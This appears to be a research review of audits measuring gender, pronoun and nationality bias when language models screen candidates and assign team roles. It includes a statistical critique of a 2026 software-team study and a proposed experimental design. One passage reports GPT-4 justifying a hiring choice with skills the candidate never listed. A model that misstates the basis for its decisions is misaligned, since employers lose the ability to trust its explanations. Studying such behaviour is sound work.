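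In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), staff of the recruitment company ManpowerGroup and an academic colleague added signals of place of residence, language and other traits to 100 invented candidates for five jobs. The resulting changes in scores and shortlists stayed within the limits they had set. Their system ranks candidates by the similarity between numerical summaries of the résumé and the job, so the result may not carry over to a model that reads a prompt and picks a team.

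None of these four audits varied citizenship or visa status, and studies of human employers conflict too much to suggest what such a test would find. Kreisberg (2021) found that Latino applicants who appeared to be born in the United States had about twice the odds of a callback as those who appeared foreign-born, and that employers penalised even immigrants with full work rights. For American technology jobs, however, *Immigrant stereotypes and differential screening* found that Asian applicants who said they needed an employer to sponsor an H-1B visa, a temporary permit for skilled workers, received significantly more favourable replies than equally skilled applicants born in the United States.

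## Which roles go to whom

Most of the experiments described so far stop once the model has scored or selected a candidate. Role assignment is unequal when selected candidates from different groups get different roles even though their stated skills, experience and preferences are the same.

Suppose a model picks two developers for a team. Both profiles list six years of Python and a technical blog, and they differ only in pronouns. The model assigns the developer who lists "he/him" to the payment code and the one who lists "she/her" to the user manual. It has excluded neither developer, but it has given them different work only because of their pronouns.

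Giving people different roles can also be fair when their skills differ. If one developer has spent six years writing manuals and the other has spent six years building payment systems, the same assignment makes sense whatever their pronouns.

Preferences are harder to handle because few profiles include them. A candidate who asks for documentation work should probably get it. If the profile states no preference, the model can only guess, and guessing from pronouns or country is unequal role assignment even when the guesses are right on average. If 60% of women and 50% of men preferred coordination, a model that gave coordination to every woman would still give four in ten women a role they didn't prefer.

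### Roles that lead to promotion

In a Harvard Kennedy School interview, the economist Lise Vesterlund defines "non-promotable tasks" as work that benefits an organisation but does not advance the career of the person doing it. Her examples include training new employees, settling team conflicts and helping others with their work. According to Fortune's *What organizations risk by letting women take on non-promotable work* (2022), women at one professional services firm did 200 more hours of such work a year than men, or about five working weeks.

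The best evidence of how this affects careers comes from *Gender Promotion Gaps in Knowledge Work* (Bircan, Friebel and Stahl, 2025), which covers more than 1,500 employees and 10,000 investment projects at a large international financial institution between 2000 and 2018. Employees did not need a high rank to lead a project, and leading one was much more likely to bring a promotion than being an ordinary team member. Directors chose women as leaders less often, and women in the entry grade were promoted at a rate 30% lower than men, so they waited about a year longer.

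New female employees waited three months longer than men for their first leadership role. The difference was about six months under male directors, and there was none under female directors. In a survey, women and men reported the same ambitions and interest in leading. The effects may differ in size at other employers. Even at this one, the gap in assignments became insignificant after 2012, when a new chief executive arrived who was committed to getting more women into senior posts.

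At this firm, the promotable role was leading a team, which many people would call coordination. In a software team, "coordination" could mean running the project or booking its meetings, which probably have opposite effects on a career. An auditor who puts both in one category could mistake a promotable role for a non-promotable one, or the reverse.

Women volunteer more often than men for work that nobody wants, but this may not reflect their preferences. In *Gender Differences in Accepting and Receiving Requests for Tasks with Low Promotability*, Babcock, Recalde and colleagues put students in anonymous groups of three and gave each group two minutes to find a volunteer. If nobody volunteered, each member earned $1. If someone did, that person earned $1.25 and the other two earned $2 each. Over ten rounds, women volunteered 3.4 times on average and men 2.3 times.

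Women volunteered more than men in mixed groups, but the difference disappeared when all the students in the room were the same sex. A fixed preference for helping would have produced the difference in both settings, so Babcock and colleagues conclude that women volunteered more in mixed groups because people expected them to. Outsiders who had to ask one group member to volunteer also chose women more often. A language model trained on records of who did the support work could reproduce these expectations as if they were women's preferences.

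### Pronouns attached to software tasks

*She Elicits Requirements and He Tests* (Treude and Hata, 2023) provides one list of roles for auditing software teams. Treude and Hata split an existing catalogue of developers' activities into 56 tasks, such as fixing bugs, mentoring others and writing emails. Parziale and colleagues later had models staff teams using the same list.

Treude and Hata wrote each task as a sentence about a woman, such as "As a software engineer, she tests," and used the translation program DeepL to translate it into Finnish and back into English. Finnish uses one pronoun, "hän", for both "he" and "she", so the first translation removes the gender and the second has to supply one. A task translated alone always came back with "he". When all the tasks were in one text, the pronoun varied with the surrounding sentences, so the researchers translated the list 100 times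 in random order and collected 5,600 translations.

DeepL wrote "he" in 80% of the translations. The table shows some of the results per 100 translations. The rows do not always add up to 100 because DeepL sometimes left out the pronoun.

| Task | "he" | "he/she" or "he or she" | "she" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elicits requirements | 6 | 94 | 0 |
| Performs support tasks | 49 | 50 | 0 |
| Submits changes | 51 | 49 | 0 |
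| Asks coworkers | 52 | 48 | 0 |
| Assigns GitHub issues | 69 | 28 | 2 |
| Writes documentation | 86 | 14 | 0 |
| Submits pull requests | 87 | 13 | 0 |
| Helps others | 91 | 9 | 0 |
| Writes emails | 98 | 2 | 0 |
| Tests | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Eliciting requirements, or finding out what the software's users need, had by far the weakest association with "he". The paper's title overstates this result, because DeepL never wrote "she elicits requirements" and used "she" in only four of the 5,600 translations. Nearly all the other translations without "he" used "he/she" or "he or she", and Treude and Hata left explaining those double pronouns to future work.

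They suggest that tasks involving communication are closer to "she". Their table only partly supports this, since writing emails and helping others got "he" almost every time. Small differences in wording also mattered. The figure for "he" was 87 for submitting a pull request and 51 for submitting changes, though the two tasks are nearly the same, since a pull request is a proposal to add changes to a project's code.

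Even a cleaner pattern would show an association in a translation system, not a staffing decision, because DeepL had no candidates to choose between or jobs to assign. The test estimates *P*(he | testing), the probability that DeepL writes "he" when the task is testing. A staffing audit needs to compare *P*(testing | he/him) with *P*(testing | she/her), the probabilities that people with different pronouns are assigned testing. *P*(he | testing) can be high even when those two probabilities are equal. For example, if nine in ten developers at a company are men and a lottery assigns the roles, men will do about 90% of every task.

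Treude and Hata could not use Google Translate or ChatGPT because both had safeguards against gendered translations, such as offering two versions. Their results therefore describe a 2023 system without those safeguards and are a poor guide to how a chatbot that has them would staff a team.

### Job suggestions without a résumé

Salinas, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *The Unequal Opportunities of Large Language Models*, tested something closer to a decision about a person. They asked ChatGPT (GPT-3.5-turbo) and Meta's LLaMA to suggest jobs and typical pay for a friend who had just been laid off. The request called the friend "he" or "she" and mentioned that the friend might have to return to a particular country if they found no work, but it gave no skills or experience. The researchers collected 50 answers to each of three wordings for every combination of pronoun and nationality. The 20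 nationalities were 19 foreign countries and a baseline, labelled "United States", in which the request named no country.

ChatGPT suggested software and quality-assurance engineering to Mexicans in under 15% of answers with each of the three prompt wordings. It suggested them to every other nationality in over 90% of answers with two of the three. The prompts for different countries differed only in the country's name, and each country had 100 answers per wording, so chance cannot explain such a large gap.

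Suggested pay followed the same pattern. The table gives the medians for some of the countries, in thousands of dollars a year.

| Country named | ChatGPT, "he" | ChatGPT, "she" | LLaMA, "he" | LLaMA, "she" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 33 | 45 | 59 | 56 |
| Mexico | 30 | 29 | 45 | 43 |
| Brazil | 87 | 89 | 69 | 55 |
| India | 88 | 93 | 80 | 77 |
| Germany | 92 | 98 | 68 | 53 |
| Ireland | 105 | 101 | 64 | 55 |

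The median pay ChatGPT suggested was close to $90,000 for most countries, three times the figure for Mexico. LLaMA also gave Mexicans the lowest pay, though by a smaller margin. It varied less by country overall, but some of its suggestions were useless, such as "Bed Warmer" and "Arabian Princess".

Both models suggested assistant, associate and administrative jobs more often to women, and trades such as plumbing and welding more often to men. With two of the three prompt wordings, ChatGPT was over 20 percentage points more likely to suggest driving, warehouse and delivery work to men. LLaMA's largest difference between men and women for any type of job was under 10 points. ChatGPT's overall pay estimates for women and men were nearly equal, so comparing pay alone would not have revealed the difference in jobs.

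Salinas and colleagues expected the baseline prompts, which named no country, to give results near the average across nationalities, but ChatGPT suggested pay almost as low as it did for Mexicans. With one wording of the prompt, nearly all the baseline answers included retail work, compared with at most 61% for any named country.

The likely reason is that the baseline prompt left out everything about having to leave the United States, not just the country's name. Someone who must leave if they lose their job may well be there on a work visa, and ChatGPT may have associated that situation with engineers and other skilled professionals. If so, the clause about leaving raised the suggested pay for most nationalities, but naming Mexico cancelled the increase.

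The comparison between Mexico and other countries is sound, but the baseline omits the whole clause that names the country. Comparing against it cannot show how ChatGPT would treat an American, or whether it marked Mexicans down or everyone else up. A better baseline would keep the clause and replace the country with "home".

Because the prompts contained no qualifications, the experiment measured what the models assumed about a person without other information. A résumé with ten years of software work would leave less room for such assumptions, so the gap might be much smaller. Job suggestions also don't compete with one another, unlike roles on a team.

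### Four software jobs

Bano, Gunatilake and Hoda (2025), in *What Does a Software Engineer Look Like?*, gave the models both qualifications to judge and a limited number of places to fill. GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot each wrote 50 short profiles of software workers. The researchers made a copy of each profile with the opposite gender, and another with a code instead of a name and "they/them" pronouns, for a total of 300 profiles. Each model then chose five candidates for each of four advertised jobs and named the best of the five, once using the gendered profiles and once using the neutral ones.

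The table gives the number of men among the five. For the neutral profiles, "men" means profiles that described men before the researchers removed the names and pronouns.

| Job | GPT-4, gendered | GPT-4, neutral | Copilot, gendered | Copilot, neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior engineer | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Engineer | 4 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Senior engineer | 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Lead engineer | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
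| Total out of 20 | 12 | 7 | 13 | 15 |

According to the paper's abstract, both models preferred male and white candidates, particularly for senior roles. GPT-4's choices of the best candidate fit the claim about men, since it chose a woman for the junior job and men for the other three. Copilot's choices do not fit, since from the gendered profiles it chose a Middle Eastern woman as the best candidate for all four jobs. This was apparently because it always chose the first person on its own list of five.

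The totals are weak evidence too. If the models had picked by tossing a coin, 12 or more of the 20 places would go to men about a quarter of the time, and 13 or more about one time in eight. The most uneven total, 15 men out of 20, came from Copilot when the profiles had no names or gendered pronouns. Other details in the profiles, or chance, can evidently skew a list at least as much as the gender labels did. The preference for white candidates was clearer in the 80 portraits that the models generated of their chosen candidates, but generating a portrait is a different task from assigning someone to a role.

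The neutral profiles don't show how the models treat people who use "they/them" either, because the models compared these profiles only with one another, and the profiles lacked names as well as gendered pronouns.

GPT-4's reasons for its choices are more informative than the counts. For the lead job, it chose a man who met two of the advertised requirements, although another candidate met six. It said he had experience leading system design, which neither his profile nor GPT-4's earlier recommendation mentioned. An employer who asked for a justification would have seen an apparent match to skills, based partly on skills the candidate had never listed. A model's explanation is therefore poor evidence that it matched people to roles fairly.

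### Rejecting a stereotype and acting on it

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, ran a much larger experiment, with 33,600 prompts covering 21 stereotypes and eight models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Each prompt asked the model to write short profiles of two people and then divide two tasks between them. In one example, a married couple, Ben and Julia, are running one workshop on management and one on weddings, and the model has to suggest who should lead which. Both people get a task, so the test measures role assignment without excluding anyone. A model with no bias would follow the stereotype half the time.

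GPT-4 tended to give Ben the management workshop and Julia the weddings. For two job openings, it tended to recommend people with Black, Hispanic, Asian or Arabic names for secretary and people with white-sounding names for executive. Across the eight models, decisions were significantly biased on 19 of the 21 stereotypes. The models refused to answer about a fifth of the prompts.

GPT-4 had looked almost unbiased on standard tests. It overwhelmingly disagreed with statements such as "women are bad at managing people", and when Bai and colleagues asked it to check its own stereotyped answers for bias, it mostly found none. *BiasLab* (2026) found that ten models even leaned towards female managers when they responded to statements about men and women as leaders. They rejected claims that men are better managers more strongly than they supported claims that women are. An employer who relied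 on these responses would expect a model to give Julia the management workshop at least as often as Ben.

The form of the question explains part of the contrast. GPT-4 showed less bias when Bai and colleagues asked it yes-or-no questions about one person at a time. It approved of women studying science 91% of the time and of women studying the humanities 100% of the time. Likewise, the models Rozado tested showed a stronger preference when they had to choose between two CVs.

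The models wrote the profiles themselves, whereas an employer would supply real ones, and this limits what the experiment shows about staffing. If GPT-4 first described Julia as an event planner, giving her the wedding workshop would match her stated skills, and the stereotype would be in the profile rather than the assignment. Bai and colleagues also caution that they modelled the decisions closely on a test of word associations, so the tasks may not resemble ordinary use.

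Training may help explain why a model can reject a stereotype and still follow it. Developers train models to avoid offensive statements, but assigning each partner in a couple to one of two workshops doesn't look offensive. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) found in *Aligned but Blind* that this kind of training can even strengthen stereotyped word associations, which they attribute to the model becoming less aware of race. Their finding about race may not hold for pronouns or nationality.

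### The word test on later models

In the word-association test, a model receives a shuffled list of words, half about careers and half about family, and writes "Ben" or "Julia" after each. The score runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means the model always follows the stereotype and 0 means it pairs the names evenly. When GPT-4 took this test and then made a decision in the same prompt, each extra point on the score multiplied the odds of a stereotyped decision by about 2.7. The link may be partly artificial, because GPT-4 made the decision just after writing out its associations.

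Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, repeated the word test on later models to see whether reasoning, in which a model works through intermediate steps before it answers, would change the result. They used 15 stereotypes for which the original study had found consistent bias and ran each 50 times per model, with and without reasoning. The percentages in the table are their average scores converted to the share of words that a model paired in line with the stereotype, where 50% means no bias.

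| Models | Score without reasoning | Score with reasoning | Stereotyped pairs without reasoning | Stereotyped pairs with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.413 | 0.130 | 71% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.589 | 0.181 | 79% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.519 | 0.491 | 76% | 75% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.462 | 0.461 | 73% | 73% |

Without reasoning, all four models still had strong stereotyped associations. Reasoning removed most of the bias in the OpenAI and Anthropic models and almost none in the other two. The Claude comparison is cleaner because it uses one model with reasoning switched on and off. The OpenAI comparison uses two models, GPT-4.1 without reasoning and o3 with it, which may differ in other ways. The link between men and careers was among the stereotypes that weakened most.

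Apsel and Jones did not repeat the decision test, so their results don't show whether reasoning also changes who gets the management workshop. An auditor could test this on current models by giving them two identical profiles, one for Ben and one for Julia, and asking for the same assignment with reasoning on and off.

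## Pronouns and country together: the software team audit of 2026

Parziale and colleagues tested whether pronouns and country jointly affect who is picked for a software team and what work they are given. Two of the three models almost never selected people who listed "they/them", a far larger gap than in the pronoun-tag experiments. But the paper's written summaries contradict its tables in several places, so anyone who reads only the summaries will get some of the findings backwards.

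The researchers collected public GitHub profiles in January of each year from 2021 to 2025. They kept users with an English biography, a location in the United States, Brazil, India, the United Kingdom or Nigeria, and pronouns from a published list that ranged from "he/him" to neopronouns such as "xe/xem". Because everyone in the sample listed pronouns, the audit cannot compare them with people who listed none. The researchers drew 1,000 of these profiles at random and arranged them in 100 lists of ten, with two people from each country in every list.

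Each model had to act as a recruiter, choose exactly six of the ten people, and give each of the six a task from the 56 that Treude and Hata had used. The prompt didn't describe a project. Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek Chat at first picked the wrong number of people, altered usernames or added extra lines, so the final prompt gives its rules in capital letters. The printed version mentions "some information" about the candidates but doesn't name the fields, so readers have to assume that the models received the pronouns. GPT-4o-mini, Claude and DeepSeek each chose a team from every list ten times, which produced 1,000 teams per model and 3,000 in all, for about $30.

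The researchers then fitted a logistic regression for each model:

ln[*P* / (1 − *P*)] = *a* + *b*(pronouns) + *c*(country) + biography features

*P* is the chance of selection. The pronoun effect *b* is zero for "he/him" and the country effect *c* is zero for the United States, so every result is a comparison with one of those two groups. The biography features include word count, tone, years of experience, degrees, words such as "senior", and mentions of technologies such as databases and web frameworks.

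### Who made the team

The table gives the odds ratios for selection. The percentage in brackets is the resulting chance of selection for a candidate who would otherwise have a 60% chance, the average when six of ten people get a place. An asterisk marks a difference that the paper reports as significant at the 5% level.

| Group | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek Chat | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
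| They/them, against he/him | 0.03* (4%) | 0.17* (20%) | 0.03* (4%) |
| She/her, against he/him | 0.79* (54%) | 1.10 (62%) | 1.05 (61%) |
| Nigeria, against United States | 1.46* (69%) | 1.54* (70%) | 1.39* (68%) |
| Brazil, against United States | 1.02 (60%) | 1.54* (70%) | 1.43* (68%) |
| India, against United States | 1.06 (61%) | 1.52* (70%) | 1.05 (61%) |

The paper's text gives 0.04 where its table gives 0.03, apparently because the table cuts off digits instead of rounding. The pairwise comparisons imply a value of about 0.037 for both GPT and Claude, or a 5% chance of selection.

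The United Kingdom is missing from the published comparison with the United States. Its odds ratios, calculated from the pairwise comparisons, are about 0.9 for GPT and 1.1 for each of the other two models. British candidates did significantly worse than Nigerian candidates in all three models.

Nakano and colleagues found a similar Nigerian advantage and, by swapping locations, traced it to the profiles themselves rather than the country label. Parziale and colleagues did not swap locations, so their Nigerian advantage may have the same explanation.

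The regression adjusts for differences between biographies, but some of its results suggest it does this poorly. Each extra year of experience lowered the odds of selection by 3 to 5%, and mentioning GitHub activity lowered them by 16 to 26%. With GPT, mentioning a communication platform multiplied the odds by 4.39, more than any country did. Parziale and colleagues conclude that the models undervalued expertise and overvalued keywords. That is possible, but it would be strange for a recruiter's assistant to penalize experience, and it is at least as likely that the experience score reflects something else about how people write. If the scores do not capture what the models responded to, adjusting for them leaves much of the confounding in place.

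### Which tasks they got

For role assignment, the researchers grouped the 56 tasks into categories and used coding, the most common category, as the reference. (The paper mentions 15 categories but names 14, which together contain all 56 tasks.) The table shows the relative risk ratios for women's pronouns and for Nigeria in eight of the categories.

| Task category | She/her: GPT | She/her: DeepSeek | She/her: Claude | Nigeria: GPT | Nigeria: DeepSeek | Nigeria: Claude |
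|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerical | 0.65 | 0.14* | 0.07* | 0.26* | 0.56 | 1.81 |
| Supportive | 0.14 | 0.16* | 0.47 | – | – | – |
| Organisational | 0.66* | 0.19* | 0.24* | 0.45* | 1.16 | 0.46* |
| Intellectual | 0.47 | 0.04 | 0.12* | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.28* |
| Requirement-related | 0.46* | 0.03* | 0.15* | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.87 |
| Information-seeking | 0.92 | 0.21* | 0.35* | 0.61* | 4.09* | 0.50* |
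| General software | 1.00 | 0.51 | 2.22* | 0.31* | 12.25 | 0.57 |
| Software | 1.20 | 0.82 | 0.30* | 2.02 | 12.0* | 1.80 |

A ratio below 1 means that, for each coding task, the group got fewer tasks of that kind than the reference group did. DeepSeek's published ratios for she/her candidates are 0.19 for organisational tasks, 0.03 for requirement-related tasks and 0.51 for tasks in the "other" category. If DeepSeek gave he/him candidates 25 organisational, 25 requirement-related and 50 "other" tasks for every 100 coding tasks, coding would make up half of their work. Comparable she/her candidates would get about 5, 1 and 26 such tasks for every 100 coding tasks, and coding would make up 76% of their work.

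A column of ratios below 1 therefore usually means more coding. For she/her candidates, all ten published ratios for DeepSeek and nine of the ten for Claude are below 1. The unpublished categories (communicative work, documentation and version control) could in principle offset this, but the plain reading is that these two models gave women more coding than comparable men.

The paper describes the intellectual and organisational categories as covering reasoning and project management, and all three models gave she/her candidates significantly less organisational work, relative to coding, than he/him candidates. If project management leads to promotion, this put women at a disadvantage, though not the one a stereotype about secretarial work would predict. The result for requirements was even more unexpected. Treude and Hata found that eliciting requirements was the task least associated with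 "he", yet all three models gave requirement-related work to she/her candidates much less often, relative to coding, than to he/him candidates.

For the other three countries, many of the significant ratios are above 1, which means candidates got less coding relative to that kind of task. GPT gave Brazilians four times as many clerical tasks per coding task as it gave comparable Americans. GPT and Claude also gave Brazilian and British candidates more organisational work, and all three models gave them more of the category called "software".

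### Where the paper contradicts its tables

| Statement in the paper | Results in its tables |
|---|---|
| Nigerian candidates were less likely to be selected | More likely than Americans in all three models |
| She/her candidates were less likely to be selected | Significant with GPT only |
| British and he/they candidates were consistently favoured | Neither appears among the significant differences from Americans or he/him candidates |
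| She/her candidates disproportionately got clerical, communicative or supportive tasks | Less clerical and supportive work relative to coding in all three models; no significant result for communicative work against coding |
| Nigerian candidates disproportionately got the same tasks | Significantly less clerical work with GPT; no significant clerical result with the others; no supportive result printed |
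| They/them candidates were consistently excluded from leadership tasks | The only task result printed for them concerns "software" |

The paper's wording is also inconsistent, since its introduction lists Nigerians among the disadvantaged while the summary of its selection results mentions their "relative advantage". The contradictions remained in the published paper, although at least three committee members review each submission to ICSE's *Software Engineering in Society* track, where it appeared. Parziale and colleagues changed some of the wording in a January 2026 version but kept the numbers and the introduction.

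One likely cause of the confusion over tasks is the reference category. A reader who expects women to get the support work and sees many significant results for she/her in the support categories can easily miss that the odds ratios show the opposite. The mistake about Nigeria and selection can't be explained this way, because an odds ratio of 1.46 can only mean higher odds.

### How few people some results rest on

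The paper does not report how many people listed each set of pronouns, and it refers readers to an online appendix for the complete results. But readers can roughly estimate the group sizes from the published intervals, because smaller groups produce wider intervals. If a group contributes *n* selection decisions and the model selects the person in a share *p* of them, the standard error of the group's log odds is about 1 / √[*n* *p* (1 − *p*)].

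The clearest case is the "she/her/they/them" group, which is almost certainly one developer. If one person with those pronouns appeared in ten runs and DeepSeek selected that person once, the odds would be 1 to 9, or 0.11. Dividing by the average odds of 1.5 gives an odds ratio of 0.07, which matches the figure in the paper's text. The standard error would be √(1/1 + 1/9) = 1.05, close to the 1.06 implied by the paper's pairwise tests.

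GPT seems to have selected this developer in all ten runs and Claude in none. The odds ratios are 25 million for GPT and practically zero for Claude, both with intervals from zero to infinity. Claude's interval for the "any/all" group is similar. These are clear cases of separation, but Parziale and colleagues report that they checked for it and found none. They also report a significant disparity in DeepSeek's treatment of she/her/they/them candidates, but it probably reflects one person who was left off nine teams.

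The same calculation suggests that about four people listed "she/they" and about four "he/they". Some of the paper's most dramatic results come from these two groups. Claude favoured she/they candidates, with an odds ratio of 2.89, and GPT was 26 times as likely to give them "general software" tasks relative to coding. GPT's ratio for giving he/they candidates clerical work was 30. In a group of four, one unusual biography can produce any of these numbers.

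The they/them group was larger, probably between 20 and 30 people. At that size, GPT would have selected someone from the group only about 15 times in 1,000 teams. That is enough to show a large gap in selection, but 15 task assignments spread over 14 categories are too few to show much about roles. DeepSeek's ratio of 48 for they/them candidates and "software" tasks is probably based on only a few assignments.

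### Ten runs of the same lists

Each developer appeared in ten runs per model, but the regressions treated all 10,000 decisions as independent. Parziale and colleagues justify this by noting that each profile belongs to a different developer, which would be a good reason if each profile had appeared only once. The published intervals are about as narrow as they would be for 10,000 independent decisions.

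The correct intervals depend on how similar the ten runs were, which the paper does not report. In the extreme case where every run of a list gave the same team, the data would contain at most 1,000 independent decisions, and the intervals would be √10, or about 3.2, times as wide on the log scale. The table shows how this would affect three of the results for GPT.

| Group | Odds ratio | Published 95% interval | Interval if all ten runs were identical |
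|---|---|---|---|
| They/them | 0.03 | 0.02 to 0.06 | 0.01 to 0.2 |
| She/her | 0.79 | 0.71 to 0.87 | 0.6 to 1.1 |
| Nigeria | 1.46 | 1.26 to 1.69 | 0.9 to 2.3 |

The they/them gap survives even this for GPT, DeepSeek and Claude. GPT's penalty for she/her might not survive, and the advantage for Nigerians might not survive in any of the three models taken separately. The three models' agreement about Nigeria is some reassurance, but less than it seems, because all three judged the same 1,000 people. If the 200 Nigerians happened to have more appealing biographies, every model would tend to favour them.

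Ordinary logistic regression also does not account for the fixed team size. This weakens the comparison between countries most, because candidates from all five countries competed for places in every list.

The order of the candidates could matter more, because Parziale and colleagues do not mention shuffling their lists. If they kept the countries in the same order, a position effect like the one Rozado found would look like a preference for certain countries. If they shuffled each list once and then used that order ten times, the repetitions would not have averaged out the advantage of a good position.

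The paper also describes a Bonferroni correction for its pairwise tests, but its significance marks match the uncorrected p-values. For example, it reports a test statistic of 2.08 with the uncorrected p-value of 0.038. The four countries other than the United States form six pairs, so a corrected test would need a statistic of at least 2.64. GPT's differences between Brazil and the United Kingdom (2.01) and between India and the United Kingdom (2.54) would no longer be significant. Among the pronoun groups, only the comparisons with "they/them" would remain significant.

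The researchers did not plan to correct the comparisons with coding for multiple testing. These comparisons yield more than 400 ratios for pronouns and country, from at least seven pronoun groups and four countries (excluding the reference groups), 13 task categories and three models. About 60 ratios passed the 5% threshold, and about 20 would have done so by chance. The number of false findings is probably higher than 20, because the repeated runs make the p-values too small. The task regressions also did not always converge properly (the software sometimes failed to settle on a best estimate), though Parziale and colleagues say the estimates stayed stable.

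### How much to believe the they/them result

A fall from 60% to about 5% would mean an impact ratio below 0.1. In Eames's field experiment with human employers, the ratio was 0.82 compared with listing no pronouns. Gerszberg and colleagues, who changed only the pronouns on each résumé, found no consistent penalty. Either team selection produces a penalty that their hiring questions did not, or the people who listed "they/them" on GitHub differed in ways the regression did not account for.

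There are three reasons to take the first possibility seriously. Having to leave out four of ten people may reveal a hidden preference, as Rozado's forced choices did, though that preference was modest and far from almost complete exclusion. The models also differ from those that Gerszberg and colleagues tested. Finally, a prompt that specifies "EXACTLY 6 people" might make a model less likely to choose a candidate whose pronouns can be plural, though nobody has tested this.

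*Policing Gender Nonconformity* (Hart, Saperstein and Correll, 2026) reports that people in collaborative settings negatively evaluate those who share unconventional pronouns. A model could have learned such attitudes from human-written text.

One argument for the second possibility is that nobody varied the pronouns. A GitHub biography can be a career summary or a joke about cats, and candidates with the second kind will often be among the four left out. The regression can account for the number of words and technologies in a biography, but not for its quality. If the models were reacting to a nonbinary identity, it is also odd that she/they and he/they candidates faced no clear penalty in any model, although this is weak evidence because each group had only about four people.

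Biographies could explain the whole gap with GPT only if almost all of the 20 to 30 people had written unusually unattractive ones, in ways that the recorded features missed, which seems unlikely. A smaller penalty combined with somewhat weaker biographies is more plausible. The result gives good reason to suspect that these three models disfavour "they/them", but it doesn't reliably measure by how much.

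A follow-up could settle this for about $15. The researchers have the profiles, so they could change "they/them" to "he/him" on each one, leave the other nine candidates unchanged, and run both versions of the list ten times. With 25 people and three models, that makes 1,500 runs, at the original price of about one cent each.

### The missing test of interaction

Parziale and colleagues conclude that bias arises "not from isolated attributes but from their interplay". Their published regressions cannot show this because they include one effect for pronouns and one for country, with no term for the combination. The researchers therefore assume that listing "they/them" multiplies a candidate's odds by the same amount in every country.

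With DeepSeek, for example, the odds ratio is 0.17 for "they/them" and 1.54 for Nigeria. The regression therefore gives a Nigerian who lists "they/them" an odds ratio of 0.17 × 1.54 = 0.26 compared with an American who lists "he/him", or a 28% chance if the American's is 60%. It would do so whether DeepSeek selected such Nigerians in most runs or in none. A test of the interaction needs one more term:

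ln[*P* / (1 − *P*)] = *a* + *b*(they/them) + *c*(Nigeria) + *d*(they/them and Nigeria) + biography features

Here *e*^*d* is the true odds ratio for the combination divided by the product of the separate odds ratios for pronouns and country. A value of 1 would mean no interaction on this scale and an odds ratio of 0.26 for they/them Nigerians, while a value of 0.5 would lower that odds ratio to 0.13.

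Some of the paper's other conclusions have the same gap. For example, it says that the models often selected Nigerians with technical keywords in their biographies and then gave them non-technical tasks, while Brazilians with similar biographies got technical ones. This claim is about the combination of country and keywords, and the published regressions have no term for that combination either. Putting several attributes in one regression adjusts each for the others, but it does not show whether they interact.

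Adding the terms to the existing data would not help much. If 25 people who listed "they/them" were spread evenly over the five countries, each country would have five. GPT would have selected the five Nigerians perhaps three times in total, far too few to tell whether their penalty was larger or smaller than the Americans'.

Whether pronouns and country interact also depends on the scale. Suppose they don't interact in GPT's odds, so that "they/them" multiplies an American's and a Nigerian's odds by the same amount. If an American who lists "he/him" has a 60% chance, "they/them" would lower it by 55 points, to 5%. A similar Nigerian would fall by 61 points, from 69% to 8%, and so lose more in percentage points. An auditor should choose the scale in advance. Percentage points are the better choice for an employer because they show how many people lose places.

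### An experiment that could find an interaction

A proper test would edit profiles instead of collecting people who happen to differ. An auditor could write 600 developer profiles with no hints of gender or country, and put each one in a list with nine other candidates who stay the same throughout. Each profile would have 24 versions, combining four options for the pronoun field ("he/him", "she/her", "they/them" or blank) with six for the location field (one of the five countries or blank).

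The profiles should be about average for their lists, so that changing the pronouns or country can alter the result. A short pilot run with both fields blank would identify profiles that the model selects about 60% of the time. The prompt should also describe a project and state that the work is remote, with the same pay for everyone, so that the model can judge candidates on something besides their identity.

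The number of runs needed depends on the smallest interaction the audit should detect. The interaction compares four selection rates, so if each version gets *n* runs and the rates are near *p*, its standard error is about √[4*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*]. With *p* = 0.6 and *n* = 3,000, that is 1.8 percentage points, which gives the audit about an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of 5 points. Running each of the 600 profiles five times would provide the 3,000 runs. The candidates would appear in a different order each time, with the same five orders used for all 24 versions. This calculation treats the runs as independent. Using the same profiles in every version should make the estimate more precise than calculated, unless the interaction varies a lot between profiles. Clustering the results by profile would account for both effects.

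The whole design requires 72,000 runs per model, which would cost about $720 at the price Parziale and colleagues paid. Newer models may cost more, but the original three are too old to be the only ones tested.

The auditor should name one main comparison before running anything. The obvious one is whether changing "he/him" to "they/them" reduces the number of places given to Nigerians more than the number given to Americans. All other comparisons, including those involving other countries or "she/her", would then be secondary, with a correction for the number of tests.

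Task assignment needs a separate experiment with complete teams, because a model that seldom selects they/them candidates leaves few of them to assign tasks to. Fourteen task categories are too many for this experiment. Three or four, such as coding, project management and support, would each have enough cases, but the auditor would need to sort the 56 tasks into them before seeing any results.

A finding of no interaction would also be useful if the confidence interval ruled out an interaction of 5 points or more in either direction. Auditors of that model could then test pronouns and country separately for the same kind of staffing task, with far fewer runs.

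## What changes the gap: model, prompt and hidden cues

An experiment like the one outlined above would measure gaps for one model and one prompt. An employer who reads the result will often use a newer model and will have written a different prompt, so it matters how much the gaps change with the model and the prompt.

### From one model to the next

Gao and colleagues made the widest comparison of models, testing fourteen released between May 2023 and April 2026. Thirteen of them judged 48,048 matched pairs that differed in whether the name was a man's or a woman's, in addition to the race pairs. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured men's names by 1.92 percentage points, nearly as much as it favoured White-sounding names. Ten of the other twelve favoured women's names, by between 0.18 points (Gemma 4 31B) and 5.80 points (Claude 3 Haiku). The remaining two showed no significant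 gap.

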